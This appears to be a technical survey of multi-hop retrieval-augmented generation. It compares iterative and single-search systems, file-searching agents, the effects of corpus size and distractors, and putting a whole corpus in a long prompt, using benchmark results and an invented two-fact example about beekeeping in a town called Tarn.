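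BridgeRAG's top five passages included on average 81.5% of the gold passages for 999 MuSiQue questions. Most of the improvement over a single search seems to come from the extra searches. Ranking the same candidates by similarity to the new queries gave 79.4%, compared with 69.8% for a single search with the same embedding model in Bacellar's earlier test, which may have covered a different set of passages. Having the language model score the candidates raised this to 80.9%. Including the bridge passage in the scoring added only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Including it helped more, by 2.55 points, on 2WikiMultiHopQA questions that compare two items through two separate bridges, such as two films through their directors.

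*DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, October 2026) tries to make each query easier to write. The model writes one sub-question at a time, and each must name everything it asks about. The model sees only the original question and a table of the sub-questions and answers so far. A second model, with about four billion parameters, selects relevant passages and decides when the table is complete. For Voss, the sub-questions might be "What does Mira Voss do?" and "Is beekeeping allowed in Tarn?" The final answer comes from the table alone, which risks losing details the model needs. If the first entry says only "keeps bees in Tarn", the year 2020 is lost and the model can't tell whether the ban came before or after she started.

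*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) replaces the retriever with agents that search the raw files using standard command-line tools such as `grep`, which lists every line containing a given string. After finding Voss, an agent could list the lines that contain both "Tarn" and "bee". This would find the ban, because "beekeeping" contains "bee", and no top-*k* limit would exclude it.

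On the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% correctly with this approach and 69.0% with an embedding retriever, and the file-searching agent cost 29% less. That agent also ran inside Claude Code, which has its own prompts and ways of managing long sessions, so the search tools may not account for the whole gain. A smaller test with GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions used a much simpler setup. Accuracy was 45% with the retriever and 61% with only `grep` and file reading, at about the same number of tool calls. Full command-line access raised accuracy to 73% but nearly doubled the number of calls.

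The agent with full access found only 28.0% of the gold documents on average, compared with 56.7% for the agent with the retriever. Li and colleagues conclude that the full-access agent made better use of the documents it found. Alternatively, many BrowseComp-Plus questions may not need all their gold documents, because part of the description is enough to identify the answer. Deleting documents one at a time would help settle this.

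Among the agents they list that were trained by reinforcement learning, ASearcher scored best on average. It answered 58% of HotpotQA questions and 24% of MuSiQue questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 with file search answered 88% and 74%. But ASearcher has only 14 billion parameters, and each score comes from 50 questions, so the gap is weak evidence about the two ways of searching.

### One search against several

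Kang and Li provide the broadest comparison on the same questions. They ran every system on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with GPT-4o-mini and the same embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. HippoRAG 2, the successor to HippoRAG, searches only once but uses a graph. The middle columns show how often the model received every gold passage:

| System | Two-hop (%) | Three-hop (%) | Four-hop (%) | Correct answers, all questions (%) | Words of passages per question |
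|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 46 | 7 | 1 | 41.2 | 870 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 53 | 8 | 0 | 47.8 | 500 |
| IRCoT | 76 | 37 | 7 | 51.0 | 780 |
| Self-Ask | 83 | 41 | 14 | 50.0 | 2,590 |
| DeFT-RAG | 76 | 46 | 18 | 62.9 | 390 |

One search found the full evidence for 46% of two-hop questions but only 7% of three-hop questions. The two-hop figure is the more relevant baseline for a two-fact test, and repeated searching raised it to 76–83%. The $r^k$ formula is too optimistic for longer chains. IRCoT's 76% on two-hop questions implies an $r$ of about 0.87, which predicts 66% for three hops and 58% for four, but the measured figures were 37% and 7%.

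Finding more evidence didn't always produce better answers. Self-Ask found the full evidence more often than IRCoT at every length but gave slightly fewer correct answers. On HotpotQA, it did slightly worse than one search (78.3% correct compared with 79.9%). The accuracy column also includes answers from memory, since GPT-4o-mini answered 23.9% of the MuSiQue questions correctly with no passages.

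A fair comparison has to hold three things equal. The first is the number of passages read. Two searches that return five passages each should be compared with one search that returns ten. Otherwise, any gain from the extra reading is attributed to the second search, and extra reading alone was enough to raise BGE's recall. Trivedi and colleagues set the same limit for IRCoT and its baseline, but Self-Ask read three times as many words as the single search in the table. DeFT-RAG's count of 390 words is also too low, because it excludes the passages that only its smaller model read, up to ten at a time.

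The systems should also make the same number of model calls. Averaged over three datasets, the single-search system made one call per question, IRCoT 3.0, DeFT-RAG 4.8 and Self-Ask 6.3. DeFT-RAG's figure again excludes calls to its smaller model. A single-search system could use extra calls to reread the passages or to answer several times and take the most common answer. Neither Trivedi and colleagues nor Kang and Li gave their baselines these extra calls.

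All systems should also use the same model and instructions to write the final answer. Kang and Li used one main model for all systems, but they trained DeFT-RAG's smaller model on other questions from the same datasets, a benefit the other systems didn't have.

It also helps to include a system that runs several searches but writes all the queries in advance, to separate the benefit of searching more from the benefit of reading between searches. Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025) tested such a system on HotpotQA in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, with ten passages for every setup. Compared with a single search, writing sub-questions in advance raised answer F1 from 31.3 to 32.3 without reranking and from 32.9 to 35.0 with it. Small gains are expected when the second query depends on the first fact. But the model also wrote exactly five sub-questions, the maximum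 its prompt allowed, for 98.6% of the questions, so better planning might have helped.

### How the second search goes wrong

A wrong bridge sends the second search after the wrong fact. Bacellar examined 50 questions for which BridgeRAG hadn't found both gold passages and blamed a wrong bridge for 38% of the failures. In 31%, the needed passages weren't among the candidates, and in 22% the model ranked a gold passage too low. The remaining 9% had debatable gold labels. These shares must be approximate, since 31% and 9% of 50 aren't whole numbers.

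The model can also find the right bridge but leave its name out of the query. *Don't Lose Entities from Retrieval to Generation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) describes sub-questions that refer to the bridge only by a pronoun or a vague phrase. "Does the town allow it?" would not help find the Tarn ban, because it contains neither "Tarn" nor "beekeeping". Lee and Lim have the model write each sub-question only after answering the previous one, and instruct it to use the bridge's name.

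Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, checked whether each new query on chemistry questions repeated at least one key substance from the model's previous partial answer. GPT-4o's second query failed this check 47.2% of the time. They interpret this rate as models abandoning poor first guesses. That may be true of some cases, but a model that dropped a correct partial answer would also fail the check.

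A system can find the right bridge and still search for the wrong fact. To answer one MuSiQue question, DeFT-RAG had to find when Barcelona signed the player whose cup goals people compared with Messi's. It correctly identified Diego Maradona, but then searched for his date of birth. Kang and Li suspect that this was caused by an instruction in the prompt that recommends asking for birth dates when comparing ages. The equivalent error on the Voss question would be to find out about beekeeping in Tarn and then look up a tax on beehives.

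Some systems stop searching too soon. In the chemistry tests, on questions the models couldn't answer from memory, accuracy was 71.4% when they stopped with too little evidence, 82.7% when they stopped at the right time, and 81.6% when they continued for too long. Continuing for too long also used more resources. For a two-fact test, allowing a few spare searches is therefore safer than stopping every system after exactly two.

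### When searching beats having the evidence

Astaraki and colleagues found that models did better with stepwise search than when they received all the gold passages at once, even though a search can at most find the same facts. They gave 11 models 1,186 chemistry questions of one to four hops under three conditions: no text, all the gold passages at once, and stepwise search with up to five rounds. After each round, the model wrote a partial answer and then either a new query or a final answer. It saw the ten newest passages and up to two from each earlier round.

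Average accuracy was 37.2% with no text, 69.1% with the gold passages and 80.9% with stepwise search. Every model did better with search than with the gold passages, although the size of the gain varied widely. Five of the models show the range:

| Model | Correct with gold passages (%) | Correct with stepwise search (%) | Tokens written with gold passages | Tokens written with stepwise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
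| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 82.0 | 10 | 449 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.5 | 70.4 | 11 | 429 |
| Mistral Large | 72.6 | 75.3 | 14 | 513 |
| GPT-5 | 71.7 | 80.9 | 713 | 5,593 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.9 | 87.7 | 552 | 3,525 |

The last two columns suggest one explanation. With the gold passages, GPT-4o wrote about ten tokens, little more than the answer, so it had to combine the facts without writing anything down. With stepwise search, it recorded what it had found after each round. Once a model has written down the bridge, it needs little more than one lookup to answer a two-fact question. Asking GPT-4o to reason in writing about the gold passages might give the same benefit without any search.

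That can't easily explain the results for the seven reasoning models, which normally work through a problem at length before answering. They did so with the gold passages too, and still gained 5.4–13.8 points from stepwise search. But they wrote about six to eight times as much when searching, so the comparison remains uneven. Astaraki and colleagues emphasise that stepwise search presents the evidence in smaller portions and lets the model correct an early mistake. The search may also have found passages that state a fact more clearly than the gold passage does, or that lead to the answer by another route.

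These results show that models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains all of them. On average, the models got 31% of the questions wrong when given all the gold passages. But many of these failures depended on the procedure. The number of two-hop questions that all 11 models failed fell from 22 with the gold passages to six with stepwise search. Some models also failed questions with stepwise search that they had answered correctly with the gold passages. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only with stepwise search, and about 11% only with the gold passages.

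Two further conditions would show how much of the gain comes from the search itself. In one, the model would receive all the gold passages and could write as much reasoning as the searching model does. In the other, it would receive the gold passages one at a time and write a partial answer after each. If either matched stepwise search, the gain would come from working through the facts in stages. A two-fact test that requires an immediate answer would then underestimate how well models can combine facts.

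## How corpus size and noise change the result

The second search for "Tarn beekeeping rule" found the ban among 10,000 passages. Whether the same search would find the ban among a million depends mostly on what the 990,000 added passages contain.

Suppose the new passages never mention Tarn, and "beekeeping" and "rule" are as common in them as in the original corpus. BM25 gives rare words more weight, so "Tarn" is now worth 9.9 points instead of 5.3. The passage about the ban scores 17.5, and the next highest, about beekeeping in Harl, scores 12.2. The gap between them has grown from 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the larger corpus has made this search more reliable.

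A single search with the original question does worse in the larger corpus, because about 150,000 passages tie with the ban instead of 1,500. A test wouldn't show this, since that search already missed the ban in the small corpus. Designers have to start from a size at which the system often succeeds, so that a drop in its success rate can be measured.

"Tarn" wouldn't stay rare in real web text, because it is also the name of a French department and a word for a mountain lake. Anyone who adds web pages to a corpus about invented people and places should first search those pages for the invented names.

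Adding passages to a corpus can't raise an original passage's rank in embedding search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) explains that, for a given query, the original passages keep their order and new ones can only push them down the list. BM25 recalculates how rare each word is as the corpus grows, so an original passage can move up or down.

### Changing only the size

To measure the effect of size, a designer has to hold everything else still:

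1. Fix the questions and their gold passages.
2. Add distractors in large steps, for example to 10,000, 100,000 and a million passages, so that each corpus contains the one before.
3. Check that no added passage supplies the answer or a needed fact.
4. Run the same system with the same limits at every size.
5. Repeat the test with different random draws of distractors.
6. Plot complete-evidence recall and answer accuracy as separate curves.

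For step 3, repeating the deletion test on the largest corpus is a better check than searching for the answer. If the facts are invented, any question that a system still answers correctly after the deletion needs a closer look. Removing every passage that contains "2031" would discard many harmless ones, but it would keep a passage saying that Tarn's beekeepers had to give up their hives eleven years after Mira Voss took up the hobby.

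The number of questions matters as much as the number of passages. With 100 questions, a score near 75% has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, which is as large as most effects researchers have reported. With 400 questions, the margin is about 4 points.

### Random, similar and contradictory distractors

A million bus timetables and a million local bans are very different additions to the same corpus:

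| Distractor | Example | What it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The number 4 bus has run hourly since 2019. | Very little, unless it happens to share words with a query |
| Topically similar | Harl has banned beekeeping since 2034. | Ranking the right ban first and seeing which town matters |
| Contradictory | Tarn has banned beekeeping since 2027. | Deciding which date to believe |

A contradictory passage can leave the question without a single right answer. The designer has to give the model a reason to prefer one date, for instance by presenting the 2027 ban as a draft that the council rejected. The competing chains that Tao and colleagues used avoid this problem because Mira and Lena can each be breaking a different town's rule without any contradiction. Results with contradictory passages belong in a separate column, since they also measure how well a model judges its sources.

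Adding distractors doesn't necessarily make a question require both facts. When Min and colleagues gave their single-paragraph model 500 distractors per HotpotQA question instead of eight, its F1 fell only from 67.08 to 53.12.

### BrowseComp-Plus at 98 times its size

The BrowseComp-Plus corpus has 100,195 web documents, averaging about 5,200 words each, for 830 questions. To find similar distractors, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected up to 100 Google results for each query. They then added pages from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, without regard to the questions. They describe the enlarged corpus as roughly 10 times larger, but it has 9,771,311 documents, about 98 times as many as the original.

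The effect depended on the type of search:

| Search method | Evidence documents in the top 5 (%) | Evidence documents in the top 100 (%) | Correct answers by Qwen3-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2 → 2.2 | 4.7 → 8.0 | 3.5 → 5.4 |
| Qwen3-Embed-8B | 14.5 → 11.6 | 47.7 → 37.6 | 10.4 → 7.1 |

BM25 improved on the larger corpus, probably because the added pages gave it better estimates of how rare each word is. The embeddings did worse, as expected. Some of this measured loss may be harmless, because Chen and colleagues counted every added page as irrelevant without checking, and a few may contain useful evidence. But the answers also got worse, so any useful evidence in the added pages didn't make up for the documents they displaced.

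The search methods ranked in the same order on the larger corpus, but with Qwen3-32B the lead of embeddings over BM25 shrank from 57 questions to 14. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the larger corpus doesn't change the comparison between search methods therefore holds for the ranking but not for the size of that lead.

The small corpus already contained the Google results, so this experiment measures how adding unrelated text affects a search that was hard to begin with. The same is true of the experiments with newer agents below.

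### Agents that search through files

The file-searching agent built by Li and colleagues runs `grep` over the whole corpus, and its performance worsens as the corpus grows. Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, summarise its scaling test on 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 documents raised the average number of tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 questions reached the tool-call limit. The accuracy figure may exclude those 20 unfinished questions, because 37.5% equals 30 correct answers out of 80 but isn't possible with 100 questions each marked right or wrong.

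Several newer systems avoid scanning the whole corpus. In DR-DCI (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent uses a retriever to copy promising documents into a folder and runs `grep` only there. It can add more documents whenever it gets stuck. RISE-BM25, by Zhuang and colleagues, works similarly, using BM25 to import up to 1,000 documents per query.

*A New Role for Relevance* (2026) introduces RARG, which ranks documents by embedding similarity and runs `grep` on them in that order. RARG+ also shows the agent a few relevant paragraphs at the start, and RARG++ also ranks the lines `grep` finds. IndexAct, the system in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026), lets the agent combine word and position conditions on an index, so it doesn't have to reread the raw files.

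Each team kept 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions and their evidence fixed and added FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu pages:

| System | Documents | Correct answers, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| DR-DCI | 100,000 → 10 million | 80 → 70 |
| RISE-BM25, original test | 100,000 → 1 million | 77 → 81 |
| RISE-BM25, later test | 100,000 → 1 million | 77 → 69 |
| RARG | 100,000 → 1 million | 80 → 78 |
| RARG+ | 100,000 → 1 million | 81 → 78 |
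| RARG++ | 100,000 → 1 million | 84 → 79 |
| IndexAct | 100,000 → 800,000 | 70–74 throughout |
| `grep` over everything | 100,000 → 1 million | 71 → 60 |

DR-DCI and the last row used GPT-5.4 nano, while the RISE and RARG rows used the larger GPT-5.4 mini. DR-DCI's folder held only about 1,000 to 1,400 documents at every corpus size, and a full run always cost about $4–5. DR-DCI answered ten fewer questions correctly when the corpus grew a hundredfold, a modest loss that may be partly due to chance. Both sizes used the same questions, so the drop is statistically clear only if no more than about 20 of them switched between right and wrong.

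When the agent ran `grep` over the whole corpus, its score fell with corpus size mostly because the searches were slow. Zhuang and colleagues ran them on a MacBook Air with a limit of 90 minutes per question. The agent ran out of time on 7 questions with 100,000 documents and on 33 with a million. Of the questions it finished, it answered 71 of 93 correctly in the small corpus and 60 of 67 in the large one. The finished questions were probably easier than the rest, but the agent wasn't reading worse, and a faster computer might have removed much of the loss. Speed also limited Lu and colleagues, who couldn't complete full scans beyond a certain corpus size, so some of the points they plot for that method are extrapolations.

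### Smaller corpora with similar text

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, used six corpus sizes, from 5,132 to 200,000 documents. They drew the added distractors from the same five collections as the original documents, which cover subjects such as medicine and finance. They made sure that no distractor was labelled relevant to any of the 93 retrieval questions. They compared four complete search systems that differ in their embeddings, how they divide documents and several other features.

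The best retriever changed with corpus size, so a designer who chose one on the small corpus would have chosen the wrong one for the large corpus. A simpler system called Standard led at 5,000 and 15,000 documents, and one called Balanced led from 25,000 onwards. Standard's score fell steadily as the corpus grew, while Balanced's stayed about level. At 200,000 documents, Balanced scored 13.7% higher on nDCG@10, which measures how high the right documents rank. Levy and colleagues repeated the larger tests three times but always with the same distractors, so different distractors might change the size at which Balanced overtakes Standard.

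Levy and colleagues also scored *faithfulness*, the extent to which the retrieved text supports the answer. As the corpus grew, faithfulness in the three slower systems peaked at about 50,000 documents, dipped at 100,000 and then recovered. They suggest that a larger corpus contains more passages that can support an answer. But if a search returned only a false report that Tarn banned beekeeping in 2027, the answer "2027" would be faithful to the text and wrong, so faithfulness can't replace accuracy on the second curve.

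Sapru (2026), in *Aethel*, ran a much smaller test, with 20 multi-hop questions about financial documents such as company filings. Each corpus kept the gold passages and added other passages from the same documents. Sapru drew the distractors five times at each size below the full 4,123 passages. The scores are hit rates in the top five:

| Search method | 100 passages | 4,123 passages |
|---|---|---|
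| Embeddings | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| BM25 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Graph of names | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Embeddings went from the best method to the worst as the corpus grew, even though the full corpus is tiny compared with the one in BrowseComp-Plus. But each question is worth five points, so BM25's score fell by just two questions, and at full size BM25 found evidence for only five more questions than embeddings did.

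Sapru defines hit rate as the chance of retrieving all the necessary passages, but the published figures don't fit that definition. The rate of retrieving all the passages can't be higher than average recall, yet BM25 has a hit rate of 0.700 and an average recall of 0.525 on the full corpus. A hit must therefore mean finding at least one gold passage. If each question has two gold passages, BM25 found both for 7 of the 20 questions, and embeddings and the graph each found both for 2. The results give little information about how often a search finds both facts as the corpus grows, which is what a two-fact test needs to measure.

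### Why the results disagree

The results differ most for RISE-BM25, which gained four points in one test and lost eight in another, with the same model and the same number of added documents. *A New Role for Relevance* attributes this to the length of the added articles, since a long article offers more chances for an accidental match. Its measurements for RARG support this explanation. At both corpus sizes, the embedding search passed 95–97% of the documents containing the answer to `grep`. But in the larger corpus, the files in which `grep` found matches included far fewer of those documents, because accidental matches had displaced useful ones.

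Some of the fall may also come from differences between the two teams' setups, because the later test measured only the 69% and took its 77% for the small corpus from Zhuang and colleagues' paper. Zhuang and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from their gain. They suggest that the added pages may have improved BM25's word statistics or contained relevant text that nobody had labelled. With 100 questions, chance could also account for much of the gap.

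Differences in the type of search explain more. Scanning the whole corpus takes longer with every added file, while an index can hold millions of documents with little extra work for the agent. An agent that can search again may still find a document that new text has pushed down the results, but the retrievers in Sapru's test got only one attempt.

The embedding model also matters. Sapru used a small one, MiniLM, and Levy and colleagues' fastest-declining system also used a MiniLM model. The much larger Qwen3-Embed-8B lost only a fifth of its top-five recall when the BrowseComp-Plus corpus grew 98-fold. The similarity of the added text probably contributed to this difference, because a financial filing is much easier to confuse with other filings than the answer to an obscure question is with a random web page.

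### What is known about two-fact questions

Most of this evidence comes from questions that describe their target by many attributes. If added text makes the page that matches one attribute harder to find, an agent can search for another attribute instead. The Voss question gives an agent only one starting point and can't be answered without both passages, so a larger corpus might lower accuracy on it more. It might also lower accuracy less, because the Voss question needs only two passages, while a BrowseComp-Plus question has about six evidence documents on average, and each extra search is another chance to make a mistake.

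Nobody seems to have published a test that increases the corpus in steps for two-fact questions without path hints. The closest is a comparison by Kim and colleagues, who gave the same systems the same 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, first with a small pool of passages and then with the full corpus. However, many of these questions contain path hints, some need more than two facts, and the comparison covers only two corpus sizes.

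Three of their systems show the range. IRCoT searches repeatedly, with its own reasoning as the query. Hi-Q, the system that Kim and colleagues built, tries to answer from one search and splits the question in two only if that fails. PropRAG searches a graph that it builds in advance. The recall figures are average recall in the top five:

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
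| Passages | 9,811 → 5,233,235 | 11,656 → 139,416 | 6,119 → 430,225 |
| IRCoT, recall (%) | 95.2 → 80.2 | 74.0 → 63.0 | 90.8 → 76.9 |
| IRCoT, exact answers (%) | 59.9 → 52.0 | 31.9 → 24.4 | 40.9 → 35.0 |
| Hi-Q, recall (%) | 96.2 → 82.0 | 75.7 → 70.8 | 93.4 → 86.3 |
| Hi-Q, exact answers (%) | 64.3 → 57.4 | 45.0 → 37.4 | 64.5 → 62.0 |
| PropRAG, recall (%) | not run | 75.8 → 57.9 | 91.3 → 74.7 |
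| PropRAG, exact answers (%) | not run | 37.7 → 25.8 | 60.2 → 52.1 |

Every system in the table got worse, but the number of added passages poorly predicts by how much. IRCoT lost 15 points of recall on HotpotQA, whose corpus grew 533-fold, and 11 points on MuSiQue, whose corpus grew only 12-fold. Assuming equal losses for each tenfold increase, that is about 5 points per increase on HotpotQA and 10 on MuSiQue. This is likely because most of HotpotQA's full corpus is unrelated to any question, while MuSiQue's consists largely of evidence and distractors for its other questions.

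On HotpotQA, the exact-answer scores of IRCoT and Hi-Q fell by about half as many points as their recall, which fits the earlier finding that models can often answer these questions without all the evidence. On MuSiQue, Hi-Q's exact-answer score fell by 7.6 points, more than the 4.9-point drop in its recall. The share of questions with complete evidence may have fallen more than average recall did, or the model may have had more trouble with the distractors it received.

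PropRAG lost the most recall on both datasets where Kim and colleagues ran it. They did not run it on the full HotpotQA corpus because building the graph would have cost more than $2,500. The good results of graph search on a few thousand passages may therefore not carry over to much larger collections.

One result gives reason for caution about the accuracy figures. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Self-Ask's share of exact answers rose from 32.6% with the small pool to 41.7% with the full corpus, although its F1 fell from 58.7 to 46.9. Finding less evidence shouldn't produce more exact answers, so the model may have worded its answers differently in the two runs.

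Difficulty also rises faster with corpus size when a question gives the system nothing specific to search for. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, count the checks a task needs as the corpus grows. The Voss question needs one pass through the corpus to find what she does and another to find the rule, so doubling the corpus doubles the number of checks. "Is anyone in this region breaking a local rule?" names nobody, so in the worst case the system has to compare every passage with every other, which is 4,950 pairs for 100 passages and about 50 million for 10,000.

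## Putting the whole corpus in the prompt

If the corpus fits in the model's context window, a system can skip the search and put all of it in the prompt. Every prompt then contains both facts, so the Tarn ban can't be left out because it ranked too low in a search. But the model still has to pick the two relevant sentences out of the whole text.

The one-sentence drug facts listed in Zahn and Chana's *Facts as First-Class Objects* (2026) took about 27 tokens each. At that rate, 10,000 passages like those about Voss and Tarn would take 270,000 tokens, which is too many for a model with a 200,000-token limit but fine for one that accepts a million. A million passages would take 27 million tokens.

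Summarising the corpus to make it fit works poorly. When Zahn and Chana had four models halve the length of a list of facts, the models could then answer only 0–80% of the questions about it. Putting the whole corpus in the prompt is also expensive, because the model has to process all of it for every question. With a list of 7,000 facts, each question cost $0.57.

### How a model picks out two facts

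Attention replaces the search. For each token, the model computes a query vector $q$ and compares it with a key vector $k_j$ for every earlier token $j$:

$$w_j=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

$d$ is the dimension of the vectors. The weights $w_j$ add up to 1 and determine how much information the token takes from each earlier one. Every distractor adds to the sum in the denominator, so in a longer prompt a needed fact must have a larger score advantage to get the same weight. If one token's score, $q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$, is 12 higher than all the others, it gets 94% of the weight among 10,000 other tokens but only 38% among 270,000.

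The model repeats this in many layers, and each layer's queries depend on what the earlier layers took in. When the Voss question comes at the end of the prompt, one layer can use her name to retrieve "bees" and "Tarn" from the first fact, and a later layer's query can then match the ban. Before that, the ban looks no more relevant than a rule on parking, just as in a single search. The model can also write out the first step, "Mira Voss keeps bees in Tarn", and then use those words in everything it writes afterwards.

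### Varying length, position and distance

In early tests, a model had to retrieve one sentence planted in a long text. RULER (Hsieh et al., 2024) added synthetic tasks such as following a value through a chain of variables. BABILong (Kuratov et al., 2024) took short reasoning puzzles, some of which require two facts, and scattered their sentences through the text of books.

A two-fact version needs these steps:

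1. Plant both facts in filler text of several lengths, such as 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens.
2. At each length, move the pair from the start to the middle to the end, keeping the distance between the facts fixed.
3. Keep one fact in place and move the other, so that the distance changes.
4. Repeat with the facts in the opposite order.
5. At every length and position, also ask for each fact alone: "Since when has Mira Voss kept bees?" and "Since when has Tarn banned beekeeping?"
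6. Ask the two-fact question with only the two facts in the prompt.

The order matters because most language models process text from left to right. If the fact about Voss comes first, the model can connect it with the ban when it reaches the ban; otherwise, it has to make the connection later.

Step 5 is the one-fact control. Without it, a falling two-fact score could just mean the model can no longer find anything in so much text. Step 6 shows how well the model combines the facts when it has nothing to search through.

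### One planted fact and one remembered fact

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (October 2026) includes a one-fact control at every length, from 10,000 to a million characters (about 260,000 tokens). In one of its planted sentences, Stuart has been vegan for years. The one-step question is which character can't eat fish-based meals, and the two-step question is who can't eat Brandade, a dish made with salt cod.

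Only one of the two facts is in the prompt here. The model has to know the other, which is what Brandade is. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 16, with one-step questions before the slash and two-step questions after it. A dash means the prompt was too long for the model.

| Model | 10,000 characters | 100,000 | 500,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 / 14 | 16 / 14 | 16 / 15 | 16 / 14 |
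| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 / 11 | 16 / 15 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 15 | 15 / 13 | 13 / 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 / 15 | 16 / 8 | 16 / 6 | 15 / 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 / 16 | 15 / 14 | 12 / 8 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 / 14 | 15 / 14 | 14 / 9 | – |
| GPT-4o | 12 / 11 | 14 / 9 | 10 / 10 | – |
| o3-mini | 13 / 11 | 12 / 8 | 5 / 6 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's results show why the control is useful. With a million characters in the prompt, the model still found the planted sentence when the question asked about fish, but it answered only 5 of the 16 two-step questions. It answered 15 of them with the shortest prompt, so it could identify what the dishes contained. The extra text mainly made it harder for the model to recognise the planted sentence as relevant when the question didn't point to it directly.

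Three open models did worse on the two-step questions. At 100,000 characters, GLM-5.2 answered 16 one-step and 5 two-step questions, GPT-OSS-120B answered 13 and 2, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered 7 and 3.

Gemini 3 Flash got 15 of 16 two-step cases right at a million characters, the paper's best two-step result at that length. That score is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 70% to almost 100%. The 16 cases also come from only two facts, that a character is vegan or lactose intolerant, each in two wordings and at four positions. The same model scored only 11 with the shortest prompt, and extra text can't explain that lower score.

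With these prompts, the models had to give an answer and the numbers of the supporting lines, with no explanation. Letting them first write up to three sentences of reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 12.3 percentage points on two-step questions and 2.2 points on one-step questions.

### When the prompt contains both facts

The same paper has a test with two planted facts. In one example, one fact is that Himalaya Inc. launched a smart wearable called FitBand, and the other is that Himalaya Inc. is based in Mumbai. The question is "Which smart wearable was launched by a company based in Mumbai?" GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of such questions correctly at every length up to a million characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93–100% at lengths up to 700,000 characters.

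This question is much easier than the one about Voss. "Smart wearable" matches one fact and "Mumbai" the other, so the model can recognise the second fact without the first. It may not even need both facts. The researchers chose filler that wouldn't be confused with the planted facts, so FitBand may often be the only smart wearable in the text. Adding a competing chain about another company's wearable would remove this shortcut. The test also has only ten fact pairs, which it reuses with different filler.

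When the prompt also stated that Brandade contains cod, the models answered 76.2% of the two-step questions correctly on average, but they gave a correct answer and cited both sentences only 49.9% of the time. GPT-4o cited the sentence about the character in 71.3% of cases and the one about the dish in 20.9%. Gemini 3 Flash cited each more than 99% of the time. Models that didn't cite the sentence about the dish may have relied on information from their training instead.

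Replacing the true statement with a false one, such as that falafel contains minced lamb, lowered average accuracy to 69.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost about 16 points, while Gemini 3 Flash lost none. Even this version may allow a shortcut, because if only one character in the book has a dietary restriction, a model can name that character without reading about falafel.

### Length matters less than the question

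Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, got a very different result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They planted a paragraph of invented facts in a condensed version of Balzac's novels and asked both lookup and inference questions. With prompts that filled each model's limit, the scores were:

| Model | Prompt length (tokens) | Lookup (%) | Inference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1,000,000 | 99 | 98 |
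| GPT-5 mini | 272,000 | 89 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 175,000 | 68 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 128,000 | 99 | 92 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 98% on the Balzac test's inference questions with a million tokens, but answered only 5 of 16 two-step Brandade questions with about a quarter as much text. The difference is probably due to the questions. In the Balzac test, all the facts were in one paragraph, so finding one meant finding the others, and some inference questions needed only one fact. The Brandade questions come from NoLiMa, which is designed to avoid shared wording between question and evidence. A model's score on one long-prompt test is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the Voss question.

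An instruction to say when the answer wasn't in the text lowered GPT-5 mini's inference score at full length from 88% to 68%, because the model then declined to answer questions whose facts were present. Two-fact tests often include such an instruction to discourage guessing, so designers should run some questions without it.

### Reading everything compared with searching

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* takes its title from a comparison on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts. In the reading condition, the prompt contained every article with a needed fact plus 20 others, about 241,000 characters in total. In the search condition, an embedding retriever chose passages from all 609 articles. These are the percentages of correct answers on 50 questions:

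| Model | Whole articles | Top 10 passages | Top 200 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86 | 60 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82 | 48 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78 | 44 | 66 |

The comparison favours reading, as the researchers acknowledge, because the prompt in that condition always contains the evidence and leaves out most of the corpus. The search found every needed fact for only 28% of the questions when it returned 10 passages, and for 90% when it returned 200. With 200 passages, the models read about as much text as in the reading condition but scored 8–12 points lower. Missing evidence on the other 10% of questions could explain most of that gap, which supports the paper's title.

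GPT-5's 60% with ten passages also shows a weakness in the questions. The search had found all the evidence for only 28% of the questions, so GPT-5 must have answered at least another 32% correctly without all of it. Many of these questions evidently don't need every fact marked as necessary.

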